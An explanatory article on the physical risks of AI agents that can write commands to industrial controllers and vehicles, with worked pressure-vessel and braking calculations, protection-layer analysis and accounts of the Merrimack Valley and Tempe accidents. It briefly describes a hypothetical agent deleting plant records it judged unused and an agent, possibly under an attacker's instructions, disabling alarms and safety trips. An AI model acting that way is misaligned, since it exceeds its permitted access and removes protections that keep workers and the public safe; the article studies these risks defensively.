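# Dangerous AI agent commands to industrial control systems and vehicles, and sending high-risk commands to a human

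## What can an AI agent do when it is connected to a plant or a vehicle?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and receives the results. Most agents work on files, websites and program code. Some are now connected to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, heaters and robots. Cars and trucks have similar control computers. A wrong command to any of these systems can injure people. One proposed safeguard is to give every command a risk score, block some commands automatically, and hold others until an authorized person approves them.

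An agent at a chemical plant could raise the pressure target of a vessel above what the vessel can bear, and an agent with access to a car's controls could send a command that keeps the brakes off while the driver is pressing the pedal. A burst vessel or an injury can't be undone the way a bad edit to a file can, by restoring yesterday's copy. Even before anything breaks, sending the old value back does not bring back the old situation, because gas takes time to leave the vessel through a valve, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in every second that its brakes stay off. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, traces many of the differences between OT and office computing to this direct effect on the physical world. Restarting the computer, the usual office remedy, may not be an option either, because the process it controls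 has to keep running.

### How a controller holds a pressure

The computer nearest the vessel is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads the sensors, runs its program on the readings, and sets the outputs that drive valves and motors. To control pressure, the program compares the measured value with a setpoint, the target pressure. A common method, proportional-integral-derivative control, sets the valve by adding three terms, which are proportional to the present gap between the two, the gap accumulated over time, and the rate at which the gap is changing. None of these terms includes the strength of the vessel, so the controller drives the pressure to a dangerous setpoint just as accurately as to a safe one.

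NIST also describes control loops that supply the setpoints of other loops, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A single change to a loop near the top of the chain can therefore move several valves further down. Language models are generally too slow for the fastest loops and don't replace them. An agent changes setpoints, as a human operator does. Operators use a human-machine interface, the screen that displays readings and accepts new values.

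Whether a new value is safe depends on the machine state, which is the current condition of the equipment, such as its pressure, its speed and whether a guard is closed. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat window. The machine has a light curtain, a set of beams that a person blocks by reaching in. The command is fine when the curtain is clear, but when a beam is blocked it could start the machine while someone's arm is inside. The paper's test cases also include a mixing tank, where opening the inlet valve is acceptable when the tank is 50 per cent full but not at 96 per cent, and switching on the heater is acceptable at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. Engineers write such conditions into the controller or the hardware as interlocks, which are rules that forbid an operation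 while a given condition holds.

Plants with serious hazards often add a safety instrumented system (SIS), which uses separate sensors, logic and valves to shut the process down when a reading crosses a limit. According to NIST, an SIS is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. Historically the two had no connection, but some newer designs let them exchange data or put both in a single device. An agent cannot write to an SIS that it has no route to, so what it can do depends partly on which design the plant uses.

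### The layers between the office and the valve

Plant engineers often use the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels, to describe the route from the business office down to the valve. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies used this model to sort AI applications in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Level | Equipment | Typical AI uses, according to CISA |
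|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory systems for one process or line | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as stores of historical readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
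| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Language models and agents, for workflow and data analysis |

CISA typically places language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that has already left the OT network. An agent that changes setpoints differs from this arrangement because its commands take effect at level 1, even if its model runs in an office or a distant data centre. CISA advises operators to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop.

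### Inside a vehicle

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units, small computers that each handle a job such as the brakes, the steering, the motor, the doors or the central screen. They exchange short messages over shared wiring, and a gateway computer usually separates the screen and the internet connection from the brake and steering units. Like a PLC, the brake unit repeatedly reads the wheel speeds and other sensors, computes a response, and operates valves and a pump. It can also release a brake that the driver is applying, because anti-lock braking works by briefly easing the pressure on a wheel that is about to lock. A command that suppresses the brakes would therefore misuse an ability the car already has.

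How close an agent can get to that unit depends on the software it works through. An in-car assistant turns speech into calls to functions the manufacturer has exposed to it, which typically control cabin temperature, windows, seats and navigation. If none of those functions affects the brakes, the assistant has no tool for reaching them, whatever the driver says.

A driving system steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, using data from cameras and other sensors. It usually consists of specialised neural networks and conventional control software rather than a language model that calls tools. Most of its failures are errors in perception or planning.

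Remote fleet tools get less attention than either and probably deserve more. They run on a company's servers and use the mobile network to command many vehicles to report their location, lock their doors, block the next start or install new software. An agent with an account on such a tool can send one wrong command to thousands of vehicles at once.

### From a sentence to a moving machine

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model a request and a list of tools with a description of each. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies values for it. Ordinary program code executes the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then either calls another tool or writes its final answer. The model produces only text, so it can affect the physical world only in the ways its tools allow.

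Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, built this loop for factory machines at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Their model has three tools: one reads a value on the PLC, one overwrites it, and one changes it by an amount or a percentage. They first gave five models 50 typed commands each on a test controller that held a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Each model carried out 90 to 98 per cent of its commands correctly. Most errors were lost minus signs. For example, GPT-5 raised the speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. Another model ran the same call twice and raised the speed by 40 instead of 20, and a third treated "drop motorspeed 5" as an instruction to set the speed to 5.

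All five models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. Each of these errors produced a valid command, and a PLC would accept a raised speed as readily as a lowered one. In one case, GPT-5 mini asked the user to confirm its reading of a command before acting, and Hofmann and colleagues counted that as a mistake. That is reasonable for a test of tool-calling accuracy, but it penalises behaviour one would want before a hazardous change.

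The system then ran on a deployed industrial machine, a robot arm that sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. The adjustable values include application speed, nozzle distance and spraying pressure, and another variable starts whole sequences such as coating or nozzle cleaning. The operator says, "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed." Speech-recognition software turns this into text, and a small language model on local hardware issues two tool calls, one to raise the speed and one to start the coating. The PLC passes a job number to the robot, and the arm moves. Meanwhile, the model composes a spoken reply describing its actions to the operator.

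The machine carries out an instruction without an approval step. Taukoor and colleagues point out that the architecture has no safety check between the model and the controller, although Hofmann and colleagues mention that designers could add safety levels or human approvals. The PLC stores a minimum and a maximum for each process value, and the model can look these up, but the published design does not compare a new value with them before writing it. Any protection has to come from the controller and the machine's hardware.

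A person starts each action on the coating machine. *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Models* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system at the University of Stuttgart in which events on physical production equipment can also prompt the model. When a sensor detects a carrier on a conveyor, software adds a timestamped line to a log, and the agent responds with a short reason and a function call, for example to run the conveyor forward with a time value of 13. The prompt includes operating procedures that tell the agent what to do in expected situations. Xia and colleagues observed that in other situations the agents usually relied on common sense and were not always right.

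### How much access agents have now

Agents differ most in how much they can do without a person. An agent with read access can query pressures, alarms and logs but can't change anything. Tatsoft, which sells the control-room platform FrameworX, says in *AI-Native by architecture* that the platform's AI is read-only by default and can write only through tools that the customer explicitly exposes. An agent that gives advice proposes an action, and a person carries it out by hand. With supervised writes, the agent prepares the command and software holds it until someone approves it. With direct writes, the command runs without approval, as on the coating machine.

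Real products do not always fit just one of these points. Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial controllers, has announced an assistant for people who run and service machines. The press release, Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations*, describes something close to pure advice, in which the assistant monitors process values, detects deviations and offers a diagnosis with step-by-step instructions. The product page, Beckhoff's *TF1700*, also lists the execution of control-system commands directly from the chat. Beckhoff's *AI for the entire automation process* says that responsible specialists review and approve all AI-generated results before execution. Together, the three descriptions suggest supervised writes, but they do not specify whether a person confirms each command or an engineer grants a general permission once. The product page still lists the assistant as an announcement,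 with a release date only on request.

Beckhoff also exhibited a version of the idea at the Hannover trade fair in April 2026. According to Industry EMEA's *Natural language control reaches industrial motion systems*, the language model interprets the context while the controller enforces the timing and safety limits. This is a sensible division of labour, provided the controller's limits are correct.

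Other suppliers leave the choice to the customer. Inductive Automation, which sells the control-room software platform Ignition, has released an early version of a module that connects Ignition to language models. The module uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for offering tools to a model. According to Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, the module contains no tools, so users write scripts for the model to call. A script that only reads a tank level gives the model read access, while one that writes a setpoint gives it direct write access unless the script's author builds in a check. In the company's download surveys, the most common use, at about 80 per cent, was help with project development, such as writing scripts and building screens. Data analysis and live troubleshooting were nearly as common.

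Two of the biggest suppliers have also built their recent agents for engineering work. In November 2026, Siemens announced an agent that explains, checks and builds control logic for SIMATIC PCS 7, a control system common in chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants. A week later, Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code on local hardware, without sending plant data to the cloud. Such an agent can affect safety even if it never sends a setpoint to a running machine, because the program it helps write may contain the interlocks that every later setpoint has to pass.

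Official products may not be the main way agents gain access to a plant. Most plants have not formally deployed agents, according to *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion article in the trade publication Manufacturing Business Technology, but an agent on an engineer's laptop works inside that engineer's logged-in session and has the same access. In one of the article's hypothetical cases, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a laptop, and the agent deletes archived production records from a shared plant drive because they look unused. The article gives no figures for how often such things happen. Still, a plant that has approved only read access for agents can have one with write access if it runs on the laptop of someone who is allowed to change a setpoint.

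## How does a wrong pressure command hurt people, and what normally stops it?

For example, a steel vessel might hold 10 cubic metres of compressed air. A compressor feeds it, and a PLC adjusts the inlet valve to keep the pressure at 6 bar above the surrounding atmosphere. An alarm sounds in the control room at 8 bar. At 9 bar a safety instrumented system trips, closing its own shut-off valve on the feed line. At 10 bar, the highest pressure the engineers designed the vessel for, a relief valve opens and lets air out. These numbers are illustrative, but plants commonly arrange their protections in this order.

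An agent with write access now changes the target from 6 bar to 12. The PLC accepts the number and opens the inlet valve, and the pressure climbs by 0.2 bar a minute. The alarm sounds after 10 minutes. If nobody acts, the SIS trips after 15 minutes, and if the SIS fails too, the relief valve opens after 20. Without any of these, the pressure would reach 12 bar after half an hour, and the controller would hold it there unless the steel failed.

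The PLC reports no fault while the pressure rises, so an operator who glances at the screen after eight minutes has to notice that the target is wrong. Setting it back to 6 stops the rise, unless the agent is still running and writes 12 again.

A sound new vessel would probably survive 12 bar, since design codes require a wide margin between the design pressure and bursting pressure. Corrosion, cracks and bad welds reduce that margin, and the control screen doesn't show how much is left. The calculations below therefore assume that the vessel bursts if the pressure exceeds 10 bar and the relief valve fails.

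### How long there is to act

Engineers call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Here it is 20 minutes, from the agent's command to the design limit. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refinery trade magazine PTQ, splits such a period in two. The first 15 minutes are the time to trip, and the SIS has the last 5 to finish its work, including any sensor delay and the seconds its valve needs to close.

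Some engineers measure process safety time from the trip point instead of the original fault. A note from InstMC, the British Institute of Measurement and Control, does this because the time of the fault may be unknowable. By that definition, the same vessel has a process safety time of 5 minutes. A common rule of thumb is that a trip should act within half the process safety time, which gives the SIS two and a half minutes. For an agent's command, the earlier starting point is more useful because a log can record the second the command arrived.

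The alarm sounds halfway through the 20 minutes, leaving the operator exactly 10 minutes before our vessel reaches its design limit. According to *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), the operator must notice the alarm, work out the cause, correct it and get out of harm's way. The paper usually limits the time allowed for this to half the process safety time. It also recommends allowing more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. Ten minutes is therefore enough to lower the target on the screen, but just too short to find and close a valve by hand.

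How fast the pressure rises matters as much as the target pressure. At 2 bar a minute, the alarm would sound after one minute and the vessel would reach its design limit a minute later, so only automatic protection could act in time.

### What the vessel releases if it bursts

Compressed air stores energy like a spring. A common estimate of that energy is Brode's formula:

E = (P₁ − P₀) × V ÷ (γ − 1)

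P₁ is the pressure in the vessel, P₀ is atmospheric pressure, V is the vessel's volume, and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. If the vessel is at 10 bar above atmospheric pressure, P₁ − P₀ is 1,000,000 pascals. Multiplying by a volume of 10 cubic metres and dividing by γ − 1, or 0.4, gives 25 million joules (25 MJ), roughly the energy of 6 kg of TNT.

That is probably an overestimate of the blast. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Calculation Methods for Physical Explosions of Compressed Gases*, Brode's formula ignores losses such as the energy spent tearing the vessel open and throwing its fragments, which can be up to half of the total. Paulsen's *Pressure Systems Stored-Energy Threshold Risk Analysis* (2009), written for a US government laboratory, compares Brode's formula with Baker's, which assumes that the gas cools as it expands and exchanges no heat with its surroundings.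 Baker's formula gives about 13.6 MJ for our vessel. Even this lower figure equals the energy in ten full gas cylinders or about 2,000 car tyres, according to Paulsen's list of everyday objects.

The choice of formula affects the distance at which a blast injures people less than it affects the calculated energy, because that distance grows only with the cube root of the energy. Halving the energy shortens the distance by about a fifth. For 6 kg of TNT, Paulsen's worst-case method gives possible lung damage within about 4 metres, burst eardrums within about 8, and a pressure wave that can cause debris damage out to about 110. Some of the energy that doesn't go into the blast throws pieces of steel, which can also injure people.

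The vessel's contents matter far more. Water hardly compresses, so the same vessel completely full of cold water at 10 bar would store only about 2,300 joules, roughly a ten-thousandth of Brode's figure for air. This is why engineers normally use water to pressure-test new vessels. The same command to set 12 bar could therefore cause a leak in a vessel full of cold water and a fatal explosion in one full of air.

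Paulsen lists explosion, fire and toxic release as the main hazards of pressure systems. Flammable gas can drift until it meets a flame or a spark, and toxic gas can injure people far beyond the range of any blast. Either gas can escape without the vessel bursting, through a failed gasket or a relief valve that discharges into the open air. Paulsen, citing a standard handbook, notes that fires cause the largest number of serious accidents in the process industries and toxic releases the smallest, but that toxic releases have the greatest potential for disaster. The best-known example is Bhopal in India, where water contaminated a tank of methyl isocyanate in December 1984. CCPS, the chemical engineers' safety centre founded after the disaster, reports that it killed more than 3,000 residents and injured over 100,000 people.

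In November 2024, a runaway chemical reaction caused a vessel nearly the same size as our example to explode at a food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* (2026), the reactor held 2,500 gallons (about 9.5 cubic metres), and the explosion killed two workers and seriously injured three others. A section of the vessel flew over the fence and damaged a home (CSB, *Givaudan Sense Colour Explosion*). The reactor had a pressure relief system, but its designers had not made it for a reaction like this one, according to the board's chairman, Steve Owens, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026). A relief valve can let gas out only as fast as its size allows, and engineers choose that size for the events they expect.

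### Putting numbers on the protections

Layer of protection analysis is the usual quick method for estimating whether a plant has enough protection. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event begins, then multiplies by the probability that each protection fails when the plant needs it. Suppose the agent sends one dangerous pressure command a year, the response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and the SIS and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100.

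1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

That is one rupture in 100,000 years for a single vessel. No vessel lasts that long, but a company with 1,000 such vessels would expect one rupture a century.

The result changes quickly if the agent can alter the protections as well as the target.

| What the agent can change | Protections left | Calculation per year | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
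| The pressure target | Alarm, SIS, relief valve | 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | One rupture in 100,000 years |
| The target and the alarm | SIS, relief valve | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | One rupture in 10,000 years |
| The target, the alarm and the SIS trip | Relief valve | 1 × 0.01 | One rupture in 100 years |

The lower two rows assume that an agent able to disable a protection does so every time it sends the dangerous command. This is too pessimistic for a slip such as a lost minus sign, which would not disable the alarm, but it may be about right for an agent following an attacker's instructions.

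*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) gives a British scale for judging such numbers. An accident that would kill one person is broadly acceptable if it is less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Between that and 1 in 10,000, the risk is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. If every rupture killed one person, our vessel would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable range with all its protections working. With only the relief valve left, its rupture frequency would be 100 times the highest frequency on the scale.

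For a first estimate, a textbook table published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses a 1 in 100 chance that a relief valve fails when needed, provided that the valve is adequately designed and the plant inspects and maintains it. Published values range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

The figure for the alarm is less well supported. Bridges and colleagues accept a failure rate of 1 in 10 without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond, has explicit instructions, can act without involving several people, and gets feedback that the action is working. Our operator has only 10 minutes, so a plant would have to support the 1 in 10 with a more detailed calculation or with records from timed drills. If operators failed half the time, the rate in the first row of the table would become one rupture in 20,000 years.

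The first number, one dangerous command a year, is the least certain, because nobody has shown that an agent would send them at that rate. For human tasks, the Process Safety Leadership Group multiplies how many times a year a person does the task by the probability of an error, and the same calculation works for an agent. Ten pressure changes a day make 3,650 a year, so one dangerous command a year means that about 1 change in 3,650 is dangerous. The best model in the coating-machine test was wrong far more often, about 1 time in 50, although most wrong commands are harmless.

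Under the same guidance, a company cannot claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years of continuous running. If an agent sent one dangerous command a year, the protections would have to act about 11 times as often as they would for a control system at that limit. Software that rejects a 12-bar target before it reaches the PLC would reduce how often the protections have to act.

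### Why protections count only if they are independent

Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if one protection's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that two protections both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. Two independent protections that each fail 1 time in 100 will both fail 1 time in 10,000. If the same fault disables both, the second factor is 1, and the pair is no better than a single protection.

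Companies make mistakes when analysing their safeguards even without AI agents. In *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) describe problems in analyses that British fuel companies submitted after the Buncefield explosion of December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour caught fire. They say a company can't count a tank gauge's high-level alarm as protection against the failure of that gauge. They also found companies claiming human error rates of 1 in 1,000, which specialists at the safety regulator consider very low and want strong evidence for. One engineer didn't know where his company's figures came from, only that it had always used them.

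In the simplest version of the method, two protections count as one if they share a sensor, a valve or an operator. A more detailed version allows some sharing if the company can show that the protections are still sufficiently independent. Even then, the Process Safety Leadership Group credits an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most.

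People can be a shared component too. If an operator's mistake starts the problem, Bridges and colleagues do not count on the same operator to fix it, because the cause of the mistake, such as tiredness or a faulty instruction, may still be present. The same should hold for an agent. An agent that set 12 bar because it misunderstood the plant is a poor judge of that setting, and a second agent with the same model and data may make the same mistake.

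Human approval and the alarm response can also fail together when both depend on one operator's belief about how much pressure the vessel can bear. Suppose an operator approves the change to 12 bar and hears the alarm ten minutes later. The operator already expects the reading to rise and may take the alarm for a side effect of the change.

When an agent controls pressure, its permissions deserve as much attention as the sensors and valves. A plant may have a separate pressure sensor for its alarm but still let one account change both the target pressure and the alarm limit. An agent using that account can set a dangerous pressure and raise the alarm limit above it, however well the hardware is separated. In principle, the plant can prevent this simply by giving the agent an account that can't change alarms or trips.

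Relief valves are valuable here because most have no software. In a typical one, a spring holds a disc shut until the pressure beneath it overcomes the spring, and an agent can't change the spring's setting by sending a command. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, recommends using different kinds of technology, such as relief valves, and physically separating protections to prevent one cause from disabling several of them. A relief valve can still fail if someone has closed the isolation valve in its path, if deposits have blocked it, or if the pressure rises faster than it can release the gas, as happened in Louisville.

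### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On 13 September 2018, pressure regulators in working order sent high-pressure gas into homes in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, Massachusetts. The accident was caused by poor planning of a pipe replacement, and AI played no part. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) reconstructs it in detail.

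The local network ran at about 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi), or 0.03 bar. Fourteen stations fed it from pipes at about 75 psi. Each station had two regulators in a row, the second as a backup for the first. Each regulator measured the network's pressure through a small pipe called a sensing line. At the Winthrop Avenue station, both sensing lines ran to an old cast-iron main that the gas company was replacing.

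Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew closed off the old main, and its pressure fell. The regulators were still responding to the reading from that pipe, which no longer served anyone, so they opened fully. This kept raising the pressure in the pipes that people were using.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:57 p.m. | The monitoring system records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 to 4:05 | Two high-pressure alarms reach a control centre in Columbus, Ohio |
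| 4:06 | The controller phones the on-call technician |
| 4:08 | Another alarm shows that the pressure has reached its permitted maximum |
| 4:11 | Lawrence's fire department receives its first notification |
| 4:16 | The on-call technician reports smoke and explosions |
| 4:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears gas rushing through the regulators and shuts them off |
| 5:19 | A gauge at one home still shows 2.5 psi, about five times the normal pressure |
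| 7:24 | Crews finish closing the valves that shut down the network |

An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell onto the vehicle he was sitting in. Twenty-two people, including three firefighters, went to hospital, and seven more firefighters had minor injuries. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave the area.

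The 2.5 psi measured at the home is only about 0.17 bar, less than our vessel gains in one minute. Most of the damage came from fires that started at gas appliances. The houses had no regulators of their own to reduce the pressure, so the appliances received gas at almost the same pressure as the street pipes. A limit that is safe for a steel tank would be catastrophic for these appliances, so a pressure command is safe only if the weakest equipment it affects can withstand the pressure.

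Tests after the accident found nothing wrong with the two regulators. NTSB investigators called the accident a common mode failure, meaning that a single event, closing off the old main, had defeated both. The backup gave no protection because it depended on the same abandoned pipe. The arrangement met the federal rules of the time, although a nearly identical mistake had caused fires in El Paso, Texas, in 1977. The crew carried out its instructions correctly, but the work plan didn't include moving the sensing lines, although at least one employee had known two years earlier that they needed to be moved.

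The alarms worked too, and the controller phoned for help about two minutes after the first one. Shutting off the regulators at Winthrop Avenue still took another 24 minutes, because the control centre could read the pressure but couldn't control the gas remotely. The Process Safety Leadership Group's standard requires a protection to detect the danger, determine what to do, and take effective action in time. An alarm doesn't meet that standard if the person it reaches can't take effective action in time, however quickly they respond.

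Remotely operated valves would probably have cut the delay in Massachusetts, but they would also give any agent in the control centre a new way to let too much gas through. One compromise is a valve that can be closed remotely but that only a technician on site can reopen. A mistaken closure could still be dangerous, because pilot lights go out when the gas stops, and older appliances without automatic shut-offs can release unburnt gas into the house when the supply returns.

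## How does interference with braking hurt people, and what normally stops it?

A driver has far less time than the operator of a pressure vessel. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when someone steps into the road 20 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second (8 m/s²). The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

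d = v² ÷ (2a) = 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 12 m

If the brakes come on at once, the car stops 8 metres short of the person. If a wrong command holds them off for one second, the car covers 13.9 metres at full speed and has only 6.1 metres left in which to brake. Its speed at impact is then:

v = √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 6.1) ≈ 9.8 m/s, or about 35 km/h

| Delay before the brakes come on | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops 8 m short |
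| 0.5 seconds | Stops 1 m short |
| 0.75 seconds | Hits the person at 23 km/h |
| 1 second | Hits at 35 km/h |
| 1.25 seconds | Hits at 44 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | Hits at 50 km/h, before any braking |

The longest braking delay that still avoids a collision is just under 0.6 seconds. With longer delays, the impact speed rises steeply because a braking car loses half its initial speed in the last quarter of its stopping distance.

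The table measures time from when the driver or a computer requests braking. Drivers also need time to see the danger and move a foot to the pedal, often a second or more. A driver who took one second would hit the person at 35 km/h even with perfect brakes, and any interference with braking would raise that speed. At 100 km/h the car needs 48 metres to stop, four times as far as at 50 km/h.

### Why nobody can approve a braking command

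The pressure vessel had a process safety time of 20 minutes, about 2,000 times longer than the car's. If a remote supervisor needed only five seconds to read a request and click a button, the car would travel 69 metres in that time, more than three times the distance to the person in the road. Holding a request to brake while someone considers it has the same physical effect as suppressing it.

Human review therefore has to happen before the drive or after the vehicle has stopped. Before the drive, people can review an agent's standing permissions, which define what its account can ever do. A fleet agent might be allowed to install brake software on a parked car but never to reduce braking on a moving one. The vehicle's own computers would enforce both rules without waiting for human approval.

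Otherwise the vehicle has to reach a safe state first. Arizona's rules for driverless cars call this a minimal risk condition and give a complete stop as their example. A person can then take a minute to decide on the next command, as the remote staff who assist stopped driverless cars already do. But a stop in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing is not safe, so the vehicle also has to choose where to stop by itself.

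### How braking can fail

In the simplest failure, the driver presses the brake pedal or the driving software sends a command to slow down, and something between that request and the wheels suppresses it. The table above describes this case.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver does not react. If an agent disables it, the car may drive normally for months until the driver fails to notice a pedestrian. A check for immediate danger alone would probably allow the command, including when the car is parked. Like raising the alarm limit on the pressure vessel, disabling AEB removes a protection without starting an accident.

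Too much braking can injure people as well. Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason, and another car is following one second behind, a gap of 28 metres. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the front car is by then travelling about 43 km/h slower. Even if the second car then brakes just as hard, that difference in speed remains, and it hits the front car at a relative speed of 43 km/h. Braking when in doubt is therefore a poor rule for software at motorway speed, although it is a good one in a car park.

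In the last type of failure, a driving system's planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, never sends a braking command. This can happen when the system is wrong about what is in the road or when a misleading sign causes an error. Every brake component works, and a validator that checks commands detects no problem because there is no command to inspect. Only a system that monitors the road independently can detect this failure.

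### What protects the brakes

In a conventional car, the pedal pushes a piston that forces fluid through pipes to the brakes at the wheels. The fluid runs in two separate circuits, so if one leaks, the other still provides some braking. If the power assistance fails, the driver can still stop the car by pressing much harder. Many newer cars read the pedal with a sensor and generate the pressure electrically, but often keep a hydraulic path that opens if the electronics lose power. Fully electric brakes have no fluid, so they need duplicate power supplies and controllers as backups.

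A hydraulic fallback mainly protects against failed electronics. It helps much less when a working brake unit acts on a wrong command to release the brakes. The manufacturer has to guard against that inside the brake unit, for example by allowing it to reduce brake pressure only when its own wheel sensors show that a wheel is locking.

Cars also generally give the driver priority. Pressing the brake pedal switches off cruise control and most automated driving, and in many cars it overrides the accelerator. This works only if there is a driver and a pedal. The current US brake standard requires a foot pedal for the main brakes, according to the law firm Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. In June 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation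 Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says that these vehicles would still have to meet the same stopping distances, which ensures that they "can physically stop when commanded". This tests only the brakes, so a vehicle could pass even if its driving software never gave the command to stop. At the time of the proposal, NHTSA had not yet proposed performance standards for the driving software, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

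The gateway computer is another barrier if it passes only a short list of messages. The screen can then display the car's speed but can't send anything to the brakes.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, sets how much care each function needs. Engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure people (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (C1 to C3). The standard uses a table to turn these ratings into an integrity level, and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

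Complete loss of braking in traffic scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which puts it at the highest level, D. Most radio faults score far lower. If the brakes and radio share a computer or a network, engineers must either show that a fault on the radio's side can't disturb the brakes or develop both to level D. For level D, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. It sets no such target for software, relying instead on strict methods of design, review and testing. It is hard to see how a general-purpose language model could meet those requirements, which is a good reason to keep one away from any level D function.

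The standard deals with malfunctions, though, and a brake unit that carries out a well-formed but wrong command has not malfunctioned. Independent automatic emergency braking (AEB) covers part of that gap because it can act when neither the driver nor the driving software commands braking. Twenty carmakers now fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, an American crash-testing institute. In 2024, NHTSA projected that a mandatory AEB standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

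Current systems do not reliably meet that standard. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

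Emergency braking also normally relies on the same brake unit as the pedal, even when it has its own radar and software. A command that makes that unit ignore braking requests would defeat both, much as closing one old pipe defeated both gas regulators in Massachusetts. Emergency braking can still stop the car when the planner fails to request braking.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a human operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

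| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | It predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
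| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |

For more than four seconds, the planner issued no braking command. The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed the woman's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's lane.

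Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The system waited whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very sudden change in braking. During the wait, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the danger remained after one second, the system braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

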